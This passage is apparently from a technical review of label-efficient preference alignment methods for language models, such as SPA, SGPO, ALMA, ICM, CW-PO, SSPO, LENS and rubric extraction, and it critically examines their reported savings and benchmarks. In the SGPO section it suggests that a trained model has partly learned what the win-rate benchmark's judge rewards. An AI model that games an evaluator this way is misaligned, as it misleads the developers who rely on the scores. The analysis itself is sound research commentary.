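Kim and colleagues tested the effect of seed set size by running two rounds of SPA from four seed sets, with the same 28,000 extra prompts each time. The starting model scored 7.58%. The last column gives the label-equivalent saving, calculated from the ordinary DPO scores.

| Gold labels | Ordinary DPO, length-controlled | SPA, length-controlled | SPA, raw | Nominal saving |
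|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 500 | 7.85% | 10.36% | 11.34% | About 8-fold |
| About 1,000 | 7.68% | 12.36% | 13.72% | More than 60-fold |
| 2,000 | 9.03% | 16.23% | 19.94% | More than 30-fold |
| About 6,000 | 11.37% | 18.52% | 23.79% | More than 10-fold |

With 500 labels, SPA matches the score that ordinary DPO would reach with about 4,000, an 8-fold saving. The 4,000 is estimated by linear interpolation between DPO's scores at 2,000 and 6,000 labels. With 1,000 labels, SPA outscores Zephyr, which was trained on all 60,000 and scored 11.75%. No ordinary training run in the data matches SPA's score with 1,000 labels, so the saving is nominally more than 60-fold.

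The ratio jumps from 8 to more than 60 when the seed set doubles, which shows how much the flat curve for ordinary DPO inflates it. That curve is also low partly for reasons unrelated to the number of labels. The ordinary DPO runs are short and train Mistral on answers that other models wrote, while SPA adds about 875 updates on answers that Mistral wrote itself. A fairer baseline would use the 1,000 gold labels on Mistral's own answers.

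From 1,000 labels, SPA gained 4.8 points and ordinary DPO gained 0.1. Self-labelling also made further gold labels more valuable. Going from 500 labels to 6,000 added 3.5 points for ordinary DPO and 8.2 for SPA. A developer who plans to use self-labelling therefore has more reason to buy another few thousand labels than one who plans to use ordinary DPO.

### What else could explain the gain

The extra prompts alone do not explain SPA's result, since two other sources of labels did worse. Kim and colleagues used PairRM, an outside reward model trained on about 500,000 comparisons, including UltraFeedback, to label Mistral's answers for three rounds. The resulting model reached a length-controlled win rate of 11.87%, against SPA's 15.39%. They also trained Mistral as an LLM judge on the same 2,000 seed labels, and the model trained on that judge's labels reached only 9.28%.

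By contrast, *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) found that explicit preference models, trained only to compare answers, picked the better of two generated answers more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did. The two findings are compatible; PairRM learned from a fixed mixture of public datasets, and Kim and colleagues suspect that it became less reliable as Mistral's answers drifted away from those datasets. A separate model trained on the developer's own pairs would compete better with DPO's implicit reward than PairRM did.

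Length accounts for some of SPA's success. The average answer grew from 901 characters in the starting model to 1,802 after DPO on the seed set, then to 2,150 after one round of SPA and 2,749 after two, even though Kim and colleagues capped the training answers at 300 tokens. Over three rounds, the raw win rate rose by 16.4 points, but the length-controlled rate rose by only 7.8. When the implicit reward and PairRM labelled the same second round, the implicit reward led by 5.8 points on the raw rate but by only 1.5 on the length-controlled rate.

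A penalty on length during labelling cut the average response to 2,448 characters after two rounds, but also lowered the length-controlled win rate by 1.8 points. The model was still well above ordinary DPO, so length can't fully explain its advantage. That advantage nearly disappears on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of ten. SPA scored 6.94, ordinary DPO on the seed set 6.81 and the PairRM version 6.98. SPA got worse at mathematics, and its coding barely changed.

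More rounds do not reliably help either. The length-controlled win rate fell from 16.23% after two rounds to 15.39% after three, although the third round used the most prompts. A figure caption in the paper describes this rate as consistently improving over the rounds, but the scores match an appendix, which states that gains appeared only up to the second round. Only the raw win rate kept rising, from 19.94% to 21.13%, as one would expect if the third round mainly made responses longer.

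Results also depend on which labels are drawn for the seed set. Three random sets of 2,000 labels led to 16.23%, 13.77% and 16.38% after two rounds, an average of 15.46%. The seed-size comparison uses the first of these, which is above average. The 2.6-point spread makes differences between neighboring seed sizes uncertain, but SPA's lead over ordinary DPO is clear because its worst draw beat the best ordinary DPO run by more than four points.

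Models that their developers have already tuned gain much less. SPA raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 24.17% with ordinary DPO to 25.03%, and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3 from 27.70% to 28.77%. Llama's raw win rate rose by more than nine points, but most of that change probably came from longer responses. Much of SPA's advantage on Mistral may come from bringing out abilities that commercial tuning has already brought out in these models.

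### Training against the worst case

If a model's own labels are unreliable, one could train it to do well even when some of them are wrong. *Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Stackelberg Game Preference Optimization (SGPO), which treats this training as a game in which the language model, as leader, moves first and an imaginary adversary, as follower, responds. The adversary shifts the preference gaps, meaning the differences in implicit reward between labelled winners and losers, to make the loss as large as possible.

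ε limits how far the adversary can move the gaps on average. With 100 pairs and an ε of 0.01, the changes can add up to at most 1. The adversary could apply the whole change to one pair, turning a gap of 0.5 into −0.5, which amounts to treating that label as wrong, or it could reduce every gap by 0.01. The language model then trains on the pairs with the resulting weights, writes and labels new answers, and the process repeats.

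Chu and colleagues prove that a model trained this way loses little on any set of gaps within the adversary's reach. But they also quote a formula that undercuts the theory as an explanation of their results. If gaps can take any value, then

worst-case average loss = ordinary average loss + ε

Since ε is a constant, the same model minimizes both sides, so the robust method has no advantage over DPO on the same self-labelled pairs. The working algorithm differs from DPO because it confines the gaps to a limited range, replaces the curved loss with about six straight segments, and solves for the worst case in groups of roughly 100 pairs. Any benefit from robustness must therefore come from these choices, which Chu and colleagues argue are necessary for stable training.

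From 2,000 seed labels and the same prompts as SPA, Mistral 7B reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.44% and a raw rate of 35.82%, compared with 21.4% for Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. But it scored 6.68 on MT-Bench, lower than the same model trained with ordinary DPO on the seed set alone. Given these mixed results, the model has probably learned, in part, what the win-rate benchmark's judge rewards.

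The ablations do not clearly show where the gain comes from. With ε set to zero, which turns the adversary off, the model still scored 19.76%, more than four points above SPA, so almost half of the lead over SPA does not come from worst-case training. An ε of 0.01 worked best, while 0.1 made training too pessimistic. In a test of group sizes, the standard group of 100 scored 13.70%, possibly because that comparison stopped after fewer rounds. In a test of noise, the model without added noise scored 26.90%.

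The strangest result comes from a test in which Chu and colleagues reversed a quarter of the 2,000 seed labels and reran the whole method. Mistral's score fell from 26.90% to 19.70%, as expected, but Llama-3-8B's rose from 33.33% to 43.74%. They suggest that the label noise acted as regularization, preventing the model from fitting a small seed set too closely. Alternatively, scores may vary a great deal from run to run, or Llama's result may depend little on what the seed labels contain. Repeated runs with different random seeds would help separate these explanations. Until then, the evidence for SGPO's robustness is much weaker than the evidence for its headline score.

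### ALMA: 9,000 labels and 100 million answers

SPA and SGPO both take their prompts from UltraFeedback. *ALMA* (Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues, 2024) instead has the model write the prompts, and starts from a purely pretrained model, Llama 3 8B. Its seed data were 5,000 demonstrations and 4,000 human scores from 0 to 10, one for each of two answers to 2,000 prompts. The scores therefore contain at most 2,000 comparisons, the same number as SPA's seed set.

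Each part of the pipeline is built from this seed data. The base model makes new prompts by reading three to five seed prompts and writing a similar one. This produced 100 million different prompts, heavily skewed toward common requests such as planning a trip. Yasunaga and colleagues sorted them into a million clusters and drew each round's 50,000 prompts from different clusters, to give rarer and harder requests a better chance of being selected.

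The model then writes 200 answers to every prompt. A third come from its latest version and the rest from two early versions fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. The latest version writes better answers on average, but using it alone led to more invented facts and weaker answers on science questions.

The judge is the same base model, fine-tuned on the 4,000 scores. Prompted with three examples and no fine-tuning, the model agreed with the reference labels of RewardBench, a standard test for judges, 49% of the time. Fine-tuning raised this to 67%. A judge that gives whole-number scores produces many ties among 200 answers, so Yasunaga and colleagues used the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each. For example, a judge that gives 9 a probability of 80% and 10 a probability of 20% produces a score of 9.2. Averaging raised agreement to 85% without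 any more labels, and training the judge on 20,000 of its own scores raised it to 86%. Yasunaga and colleagues did not try averaging with the model before fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the 86% required the human scores.

In each of ten rounds, the model learns to imitate the highest-scoring answer to every prompt. Each round restarts training from the pretrained model on all the data collected so far, which limits the build-up of errors across rounds. When Yasunaga and colleagues used DPO instead of imitation in the first few rounds, it worked about as well.

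The final model had a length-controlled win rate of 22.8%, compared with 22.9% for Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta tuned from the same pretrained model with millions of annotations. Averaged over five sets of prompts, GPT-4o gave ALMA's answers 8.22 out of 10 and the Instruct model's 8.25. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on the 5,000 demonstrations, which alone raised the pretrained model's score from 4.00 to 7.94. The judge, the synthetic prompts and all ten rounds added another 0.28. That closed nearly all of the remaining gap to the Instruct model, but the scale leaves little room to tell good models apart, since 5,000 demonstrations alone came so close to the Instruct model's score.

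ALMA uses computation to save labels. It generated about 100 million answers and kept half a million. The run used 512 H100 processors for five days, or about 61,000 processor-hours. At an assumed $2 per processor-hour, it would cost roughly $120,000, enough to buy 400,000 comparisons at the crowdworker price in AlpacaFarm. SPA needs far less computation, taking five to six hours per 10,000 prompts on four older processors. ALMA makes economic sense where labels cost much more than crowdwork, for instance when only specialists can give them. Yasunaga and colleagues did not vary the amount of seed data, so their result doesn't show whether fewer than 9,000 examples would have been enough.

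### Starting without a seed set

Kim and colleagues also tried SPA without a seed set. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct, which its developer had already tuned, as the latest model and the pretrained Mistral as the reference. The implicit reward then measures how much the developer's tuning raised the probability of an answer, so it favors answers that sound like an assistant's. The length-controlled win rate rose from 10.14% to 11.59%, and the raw win rate from 6.31% to 9.79%.

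That 1.5-point gain is smaller than the 2.8 points SPA added to the other Mistral model with 500 gold labels. The comparison is rough because the two experiments began from different models, and the Instruct version had already been trained on whatever data its developer used. SPA's scores also rose with the size of the seed set, which is better evidence that gold labels matter because the model and the extra prompts stayed the same.

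Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, went further and removed labels altogether. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), assumes that a pretrained model already has a concept of a helpful answer and only needs to apply it consistently. It searches for a set of labels that support one another. If the label on one pair favors honesty over lying, and the label on another favors correct code over code that cheats its tests, a pretrained model that sees the first label will find the second more probable. A set of labels D gets the score

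U(D) = α × (sum of log-probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α sets the balance between the two parts. For preferences, a contradiction is a pair of labels that rank A above B and B above A. Without this rule, the search on preference data almost always ends with the same label everywhere, which is perfectly predictable and useless. The search begins with eight random labels. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds likeliest in light of the others, repairs any contradictions and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on it sometimes accepts a lower score as well, to avoid getting stuck.

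Wen and colleagues tested ICM on about 2,000 preference pairs from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, using the pretrained Llama 3 70B. After fine-tuning on the ICM labels, the model agreed with the majority vote of four people on 68.0% of test pairs, compared with 65.5% after fine-tuning on labels from single crowdworkers and 65.2% on labels from GPT-4o. They also used ICM with the pretrained version of Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs, trained a reward model on those pairs and used it to train an assistant. They trained another version of the assistant using Anthropic's human labels. The two had the same average score when graded by Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, but the assistant trained with ICM labels scored higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and code.

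Results on Alpaca are only weak evidence that seed sets are unnecessary, because models do well on it even without good labels. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (2026), Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that showing the model a single Alpaca example with a random label brought it within one point of its accuracy with several correctly labelled examples. Fine-tuning on the model's first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched fine-tuning on gold labels.

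*Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* reports that gold labels pulled ahead of label-free methods when the training set grew from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on gold labels gained around ten points, while the label-free methods gained less, did not improve or fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues infer that small training runs mostly bring out what a model already knows, and that large ones teach it something new. They did not run ICM at the larger size and had trouble reproducing it at the smaller one. On Alpaca, the accuracy of ICM's labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples, and someone without gold labels would have no way of knowing when to stop the search.

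### What the model cannot guess

Coherence can only find a preference that is already salient in the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues tested ICM on an arbitrary preference, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and it did no better than chance. Nothing in the prompts indicated that the sun mattered, so no amount of computation could have found the rule, but a few dozen labels probably would have revealed it.

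A model may also settle on the wrong concept when the right one is available. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) asked for labels on whether political statements were factually correct. Almost every label-free method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. On mathematics problems, a note in the prompt that some character agreed with one of the solutions lowered most methods' accuracy by more than ten points. The experiments used a related method that takes less compute than ICM, not ICM itself. Adding labels from an easier task helped only some of the time. A seed set should do better, because its labels come from the preference being learned.

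In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to 2,024 everyday moral judgments from Norm Bank, such as whether it is polite to quit a job without notice. For all four models tested, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81% of the time. On a second benchmark, ETHICS, fine-tuning on ICM's labels did about as well as fine-tuning on human labels for most kinds of question. Results were weakest on the utilitarian questions, which ask which of two similar situations is more pleasant. On these, Llama 3.1 8B improved only from 52% to 60%. Of all the tasks, these questions are the most similar to a preference pair with two decent answers.

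*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) suggests how labels and coherence could together determine what a model learns. Many different behaviors fit a small seed set perfectly, so a model trained on fit alone may learn a bad one. The paper proposes choosing, among the behaviors that fit, the one to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability. The labels then have to supply only the information that the pretrained model lacks. A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit, so picking out a preference to which the pretrained model gives odds of one in a million takes roughly 20 labels at minimum. Noise would raise that number, and actual training is much less efficient, but the minimum is far below a thousand.

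The main experiments with SPA, SGPO and ALMA all measured general helpfulness, which a pretrained model can largely predict without the seed labels. An unusual preference, such as one company's house style, would therefore be a better test of a small seed set.

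## Experiments that turn the seed set into a separate labeller or a list of criteria

A developer can use the seed set to build a separate labeller instead of having a model label its own answers, and check it against a few held-out labels before using it to label the remaining data. The labeller may be a small neural network, a cut-off on a score, or a list of written criteria for an LLM judge. These experiments used between 70 and more than 14,000 labels.

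### A small model that labels the rest

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* introduces confidence-weighted preference optimization (CW-PO). It is meant for a developer who has a large pool of answer pairs and human labels for only part of it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small reward model, of 125 or 500 million parameters, on the labelled pairs with the usual Bradley–Terry loss.
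2. Use it to score both answers in every unlabelled pair, and mark the higher-scoring answer as preferred.
3. Train a much larger model on these machine-labelled pairs with DPO, multiplying each pair's loss by a weight.

The weight is

weight = 2 × (σ(s_w − s_l) − 0.5)

where s_w and s_l are the small model's scores for the answers it prefers and rejects. If the two scores are equal, the weight is 0 and the pair has no effect. A gap of 1 corresponds to 73% confidence and gives a weight of 0.46. A gap of 3 corresponds to 95% confidence and gives 0.91.

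If p is the small model's confidence, the weight is 2p − 1, the chance that the label is right minus the chance that it is wrong. At the start of DPO, this weight gives each pair the same gradient as a soft label of p. Later, a soft label stops raising the larger model's confidence once that confidence reaches p, while a weighted hard label keeps raising it.

Active selection is compatible with CW-PO, although its preference for pairs with p near 0.5 seems to be the opposite advice. Active selection chooses which pairs people should label, while CW-PO determines when to trust a model's labels. When p is near 0.5, it is still unclear which answer is better, so a human label is useful and a small model's label is unreliable.

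The main experiments used HH-RLHF (Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness), UltraFeedback, and TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts). The main measure was gold reward accuracy, the share of prompts on which an outside reward model scores the trained model's answer above the starting model's, so 50% means no improvement.

On HH-RLHF, training on only the 30% of machine labels with the highest confidence worked better than training on human labels for the whole pool. The average score was 70.0% against 65.7% for a 1.3-billion-parameter model, and 66.9% against 60.4% for a 7-billion-parameter model. Weighting all the pairs worked even better.

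It is surprising that a labeller can outperform the people it learned from, especially since the small models agreed with held-out human labels only about 65% of the time. This is probably because crowdworkers' choices are often inconsistent in ways a small model can't reproduce. The model learns the broad pattern and applies it everywhere, and the weights then remove the pairs where that pattern is a poor guide to which response is better.

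At this size, a separate labeller is also more accurate than the implicit reward. The dedicated reward models averaged 64.8% accuracy, compared with 53.8% when the same small models were trained with DPO and labelled pairs by implicit reward, as SPA does with a 7-billion-parameter model. Making the labeller bigger raised accuracy only a little, from 62.5% at half a billion parameters to 65.7% at 7 billion.

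### What 20% of the labels comes to

The main claim is that CW-PO with 20% of the human labels beats ordinary DPO with all of them. The main text equates 20% of HH-RLHF with 34,000 labels, but according to an appendix, only 70,781 training pairs remained after long examples were removed, and 20% of those is about 14,000. Neither number is small for this field, since even 14,000 is 14 times the thousand-label baseline and more than twice the largest seed set in the SPA experiments.

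The evidence for the claim is also weak. CW-PO scored 70.3% and the fully labelled model 69.7%, each in a single run. Scores on different thirds of the test set typically varied by one to five points. In another comparison on the same data, models trained on all the human labels scored 71.9% and 72.7%.

The results with 30% of the labels are more convincing. CW-PO beat full human labelling in seven of eight comparisons, by between 1.0 and 12.3 points, and lost the eighth by 2.0. However, the larger models first learned to imitate the answers their labels marked as preferred, so the CW-PO and human-label models seem to have had different starting versions. Gold reward accuracy compares each model with its own starting version. A direct comparison of two 7-billion-parameter models removes some of this doubt. The outside reward model scored the CW-PO model's answer higher on more than half the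 prompts in each of the four datasets.

There is less reason to expect CW-PO to work with a seed set of only a few hundred or a thousand labels. On the combined HH-RLHF data, the 125-million-parameter labeller reached 61.9% accuracy with 30% of the labels but only 56.7% with 10% (about 7,000 labels). At an accuracy that close to chance, few of its confident labels may be useful.

The labeller also works only on answers like those it learned from. In one test, the larger model kept writing new answers during training and the small model labelled them. Gold reward accuracy on HH-RLHF was 55.1%, compared with 85.3% when a ready-made reward model did the labelling. On TL;DR it was 46.2%, so training had made the model slightly worse. A developer therefore can't extend a small seed set by having the model write more pairs, and must already have unlabelled pairs from the same source as the labelled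 ones.

The labeller did best at helpfulness when most of the labels in its seed set concerned helpfulness. When 80% concerned harmlessness, the larger model's helpfulness score was 60.5%, compared with 63.6% when the labels were evenly split.

### A cut-off for answers that have no partner

Many organizations have no spare pairs but have thousands of single answers, such as the demonstrations they used for supervised fine-tuning. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small seed set to sort such answers into good and bad. Its method, SSPO, defines an answer's reward as the average log-probability of its tokens under the model being trained, multiplied by a constant, so it needs no reference model.

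Each training step works as follows:

1. Compute the rewards of the labelled winners and losers in the batch, and smooth each group into a curve showing how common each reward is.
2. Find the cut-off that misplaces the fewest answers, counting winners below it and losers above it. Blend it with the cut-offs from earlier batches so that it doesn't jump around.
3. Label each unpaired answer good if its reward is above the cut-off and bad if it is below.
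4. Make the good answers likelier and the bad ones less likely, while also training on the labelled pairs in the usual way.

At first the labelled pairs get all the weight. Their weight then decays toward their share of the data, about 3% with 611 labelled pairs and 20,786 unpaired answers.

Lee and colleagues support the cut-off with a theorem. It assumes that the winners' rewards cluster around one average and the losers' around a lower one, with few extreme values. If the averages are far enough apart, then with high probability a single cut-off separates all the labelled winners from all the labelled losers.

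If both groups have the same spread, the formula requires their averages to be about nine standard deviations apart to separate 611 winners from 611 losers with 95% certainty. More labels make the condition harder to meet, because more answers could land on the wrong side. In the actual training runs, the two groups overlapped considerably in the early stages, so the theorem is of little use for judging how accurate the labels are in practice.

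More fundamentally, a single cut-off requires rewards to be comparable across prompts, but the labelled pairs only compare answers to the same prompt. Since the reward is an average log-probability, the cut-off may partly sort answers by how predictable their subject is.

The method does well when this assumption holds. In a toy task, the right answer was always the shortest word in a list and the wrong one the longest, so a good answer looked much the same for every prompt. SSPO reached 84.1% accuracy with ten labelled pairs and 1,000 unpaired samples, compared with 76.2% for the best of three methods that used only the labelled pairs.

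The main experiments used 611 or 6,113 pairs from UltraFeedback, with unpaired answers from UltraChat, a collection of conversations generated with ChatGPT. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Method | 611 labels | 6,113 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 17.0% | 18.0% |
| SPA | 18.2% | 19.1% |
| DPO plus imitation of the unpaired answers | 26.5% | 29.5% |
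| SSPO | 26.7% | 30.0% |

SSPO with 611 labels beat SPA with all 61,135 labels, which scored 26.2%. The third row of the table suggests that this gain came mostly from imitating the unpaired answers rather than from a hundredfold saving in labels. The model in that row used the same labels and unpaired answers as SSPO, but it imitated every unpaired answer as if it were good, with no cut-off or sorting, and came within 0.2 points of SSPO.

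Simply adding the UltraChat answers gives 9.5 of the 9.7 points that SSPO gained over ordinary DPO with 611 labels. Measured against this stronger baseline, SSPO reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.2 to 1.6, depending on how one interpolates between the two label counts, and the 0.2-point difference could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues interpret the comparison as evidence that sorting the answers is better than imitating them all, but it is better evidence that 20,000 good demonstrations can help more than thousands of extra preference labels.

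Results on other models were mixed. With 611 labels, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 14.8%, compared with 14.9% for the best rival method. With 6,113 labels, it scored 20.7%, four points above the best rival. But in the SPA experiments, the same model scored 21.4% before any further training. All of these methods may therefore have made it worse, although the conditions may have differed.

The smallest seed set had only 125 pairs, on business topics, with about 17,000 unpaired answers from the same field. On a Llama-based finance model, SSPO beat all its rivals, the best of which scored only 3.6% on AlpacaEval. With 1,093 medical pairs and a Mistral-based model, no method beat ordinary DPO, which scored 8.7%. AlpacaEval consists of general questions, so these results don't show whether the models gave better medical or business advice.

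### Synthetic pairs without any text

LENS, a method from Tao and colleagues, creates synthetic preference pairs without generating or collecting new answers. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses internally to represent answers. An autoencoder, a small network that learns to compress data and rebuild it, reduces each answer's embedding to 16 numbers. LENS adds a little random noise to those numbers and expands the result back into a full embedding. Each altered embedding keeps the original answer's label as winner or loser, so each labelled pair yields several synthetic ones. A small network then learns to predict rewards from the real and synthetic embeddings.

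Nobody judges the new pairs, so they can't contain new information about what people prefer. But training on them can teach the reward model that answers similar to a good answer are probably good too. This makes it harder for the model to overfit to accidental details of a small seed set.

Tao and colleagues prove that the reward gap in a synthetic pair is at least the gap in the original pair, minus an amount that grows with the noise and with the autoencoder's errors. Pairs with a large gap are therefore safe to alter, but pairs with a small gap may end up with the wrong label. In practice, a noise variance of 0.01 worked best. A variance of 0.001 gave too little variety, and a variance of 1 gave unrealistic embeddings.

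According to a second theorem, the synthetic pairs reduce the reward model's error if the seed set is large enough, but the required size depends on an unspecified constant. If that constant were 1, the seed set would need more than 4,096 pairs for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. Most of the experiments used 1,000, so the theorem doesn't clearly cover them.

In the main test, each reward model picked the best of 16 answers to every prompt, and Skywork, a large outside reward model, scored the picks. The table shows the average score on HH-RLHF with 1,000 human-labelled pairs as the starting set.

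| Source of the extra pairs | Seed set only | 4 times the data | 8 times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answers, labelled by a trained reward model | 1.49 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| New answers, labelled by the model itself as judge | 1.49 | 1.59 | 1.77 |
| Noise added directly to the embeddings | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
| LENS | 1.43 | 1.94 | 2.20 |

LENS did best, even though the first method used an outside reward model. Adding noise without the autoencoder gave almost no improvement, so the compression step matters. The results on TL;DR showed the same pattern. LENS also needed less computation, taking 0.4 hours on a single processor for the eightfold set, compared with 5.2 hours for the method that wrote new text.

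These scores have no natural unit, so it's hard to say how much better 2.20 is than 1.93. Tao and colleagues give some idea with a separate test, in which they used two of the reward models to choose answers for supervised fine-tuning. In 61% of comparisons, GPT-4 preferred the model tuned on the LENS choices to the one tuned on the choices of a reward model trained on synthetic text.

With 100 labelled pairs, LENS with four times the data raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93. Ordinary training with 1,000 pairs reached 1.43. Interpolating between 100 and 1,000 pairs suggests that ordinary training would need roughly 200 to 400 labels to reach 0.93, so LENS needs two to four times fewer. This saving is much smaller than those for SPA or SSPO, but the comparison is fairer because LENS and its baseline use the same labels and the same underlying model. The main weakness is that the scores came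 from a reward model, with no human judges.

### Criteria written from 70 pairs

A seed set can also be turned into a list of criteria that a person can read. In *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) extract such a list from preference pairs and give it to an LLM judge, without training any model. They used 70 pairs from their main source, HelpSteer3, or about 1.5% of that set of human-labelled comparisons.

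The method first shows a capable model, Qwen3-32B, a labelled pair and asks it for criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better. The model then judges the same pair using only those criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. With its first criteria, the model picked the preferred answer in about 86% of the HelpSteer3 pairs, and repeated revision raised this to 96%.

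This check tests each criterion only on the pair it came from, so if the annotator labelled that pair wrongly, the model will keep revising the criterion until it supports the wrong label.

Dozens of pairs produce many overlapping criteria, so the next step is to choose a varied subset. Xie and colleagues turn each criterion into an embedding and measure the coverage of a set of m criteria by

coverage = ½ log det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

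where the columns of E are the embeddings and ε is a constant, set to 0.5. This is the same idea as D-optimal design, applied to criteria instead of pairs. Suppose every embedding has length 1. A single criterion has a coverage of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves it at 0.80, while adding a completely unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. The method repeatedly adds whichever criterion raises coverage most.

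The method processes pairs in batches of ten and stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing. It stopped after the seventh batch, with about 60 criteria. A language model then arranges these under five headings, each with a few specific checks.

New criteria therefore began to resemble old ones at seventy pairs, but more pairs might still have improved the judge. Because coverage is divided by m, near-repeats lower the coverage of a long list, and the choice of ε affects how soon that happens. A different ε could have stopped the process earlier or later with the same preferences.

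### How much the judge already knew

To show what the 70 pairs contributed, the table compares each judge's scores under three sets of instructions: only a basic request to choose, a hand-written prompt adapted from the benchmark Arena-Hard, and the criteria from the 70 pairs. The scores are the percentage of correct choices on RewardBench 2, a test for judges and reward models, and the average percentage across four such tests.

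| Judge and test | No criteria | Hand-written prompt | Criteria from 70 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, RewardBench 2 | 74.37 | 78.93 | 80.91 |
| Qwen3-8B, four-test average | 81.84 | 82.25 | 84.60 |
| Qwen3-32B, RewardBench 2 | 75.55 | 83.22 | 82.27 |
| Qwen3-32B, four-test average | 82.47 | 82.92 | 86.26 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, RewardBench 2 | 86.70 | 84.99 | 86.90 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, four-test average | 86.33 | 87.77 | 88.85 |

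Without the criteria, Qwen3-8B chose correctly 74% of the time on RewardBench 2, and the criteria added 6.5 points. The hand-written prompt, which used no preference pairs, added 4.6 points, so at most about 2 points of the gain depended on the pairs. With Qwen3-32B, the hand-written prompt did better than the criteria on this test.

The learned criteria do better on average, beating the hand-written prompt by 1.1 to 3.3 points. The prompt was also less reliable, and on one test it lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by more than seven points. The pairs seem to have helped, but much less than a comparison with the bare judge suggests. An afternoon spent improving the prompt might close the rest of the gap.

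The gain is at least repeatable. Qwen3-8B averaged 80.8% on RewardBench 2 over five complete runs, each with a different sample of pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Simply showing the judge five labelled pairs as examples lowered its four-test average from 81.84% to 79.32%.

Xie and colleagues also make a much bolder comparison. Qwen3-8B with their criteria beat a Skywork reward model of the same size trained on 26 million pairs, from which they calculate a reduction in data of about 370,000-fold. But that Skywork model averaged 81.98% on the four tests, and Qwen3-8B scored 81.84% without any criteria, so its developer's training had made it almost as accurate before any of the 70 pairs were used. Qwen3-8B also used more computation per decision, since on RewardBench 2 it took a majority vote of ten verdicts. A different 8-billion-parameter Skywork model averaged 90.93%, higher than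 any judge in the table.

The criteria help explain why the pairs added so little. The five headings cover factual accuracy, compliance with the user's requirements, clarity and structure, thorough coverage, and faithfulness to the context or story. The checks under them include giving exactly the requested number of items and admitting uncertainty instead of guessing. Most people could have written this list without looking at any data. Criteria from GPT-4-labelled pairs worked almost as well as criteria from human-labelled pairs, averaging 84.42% across four tests for Qwen3-8B. This suggests that the method mainly gets the model to state a general idea of quality it already had and apply it more carefully.

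Applying written criteria carefully helps in some cases, but the criteria can't help much if the judge is unable to follow them. Qwen3-32B improved most, from 57% to 82%, on questions with several acceptable answers. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker judge, rose only from 43.8% to 45.4% on RewardBench 2.

The choice of criteria mattered more than checking whether they predicted the label. Picking them at random instead of by coverage lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.2 points. Revising them without this check lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points there, but by 2.3 points on another test.

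Xie and colleagues also used the judge to label pairs for DPO. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 36.2% to 42.2%, slightly above the 41.5% that another study reported for training on Skywork's labels. They did not train a model on labels the same judge produced without the criteria, so it isn't clear how much of the six-point gain came from the criteria.

### Labels, outside help and the chance to correct mistakes

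The methods differ so much in what they need that the number of labels alone is a poor basis for choosing between them.

| Method | Labels | What else it needs | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CW-PO | About 14,000 or more | Many unlabelled pairs from the same source | Scores for each pair |
| SSPO | 125 to 6,113 | About 17,000 to 21,000 finished answers | Which answers fall above the cut-off |
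| LENS | 100 to 1,000 in small-seed tests | A model to supply embeddings | Scores only, as the synthetic pairs contain no text |
| Written criteria | 70 | Capable models to write and apply the criteria | The whole list |

CW-PO and LENS depend least on a stronger model. The labeller in CW-PO is far smaller than the model it trains, and LENS uses embeddings from an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model. SSPO needs no judge, but it does need thousands of good answers, which ChatGPT wrote in the main experiment. Written criteria need the fewest labels but the most capable judge, so they are hard to use when a developer can't send data to a large model or afford to run one.

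Only written criteria let a person correct a mistake directly. Suppose a hospital's seed set contains mostly long answers, so a method learns to prefer length. With CW-PO or LENS, someone would have to notice the pattern in the scores and collect new labels to counter it. With a written list, they could see a criterion that rewards detail, delete it and run the judge again on the labelled pairs. Xie and colleagues similarly removed each heading in turn. Removing the one on clarity lowered accuracy by 7.1 points, and removing the one on faithfulness to context lowered it by 3.7.

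Editing the list does not give complete control, because the judge's own biases, such as favouring longer text, affect how it applies any criteria. People also can't put every preference into words. If editors can reliably tell which of two paragraphs sounds like their magazine but can't explain why, a small reward model trained on their choices may pick up what a list of criteria would miss. Comparing the reward model's choices with the judge's also provides a check on both, and the pairs on which they disagree would be sensible ones to show the editors next.

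## Experiments on choosing which pairs to label

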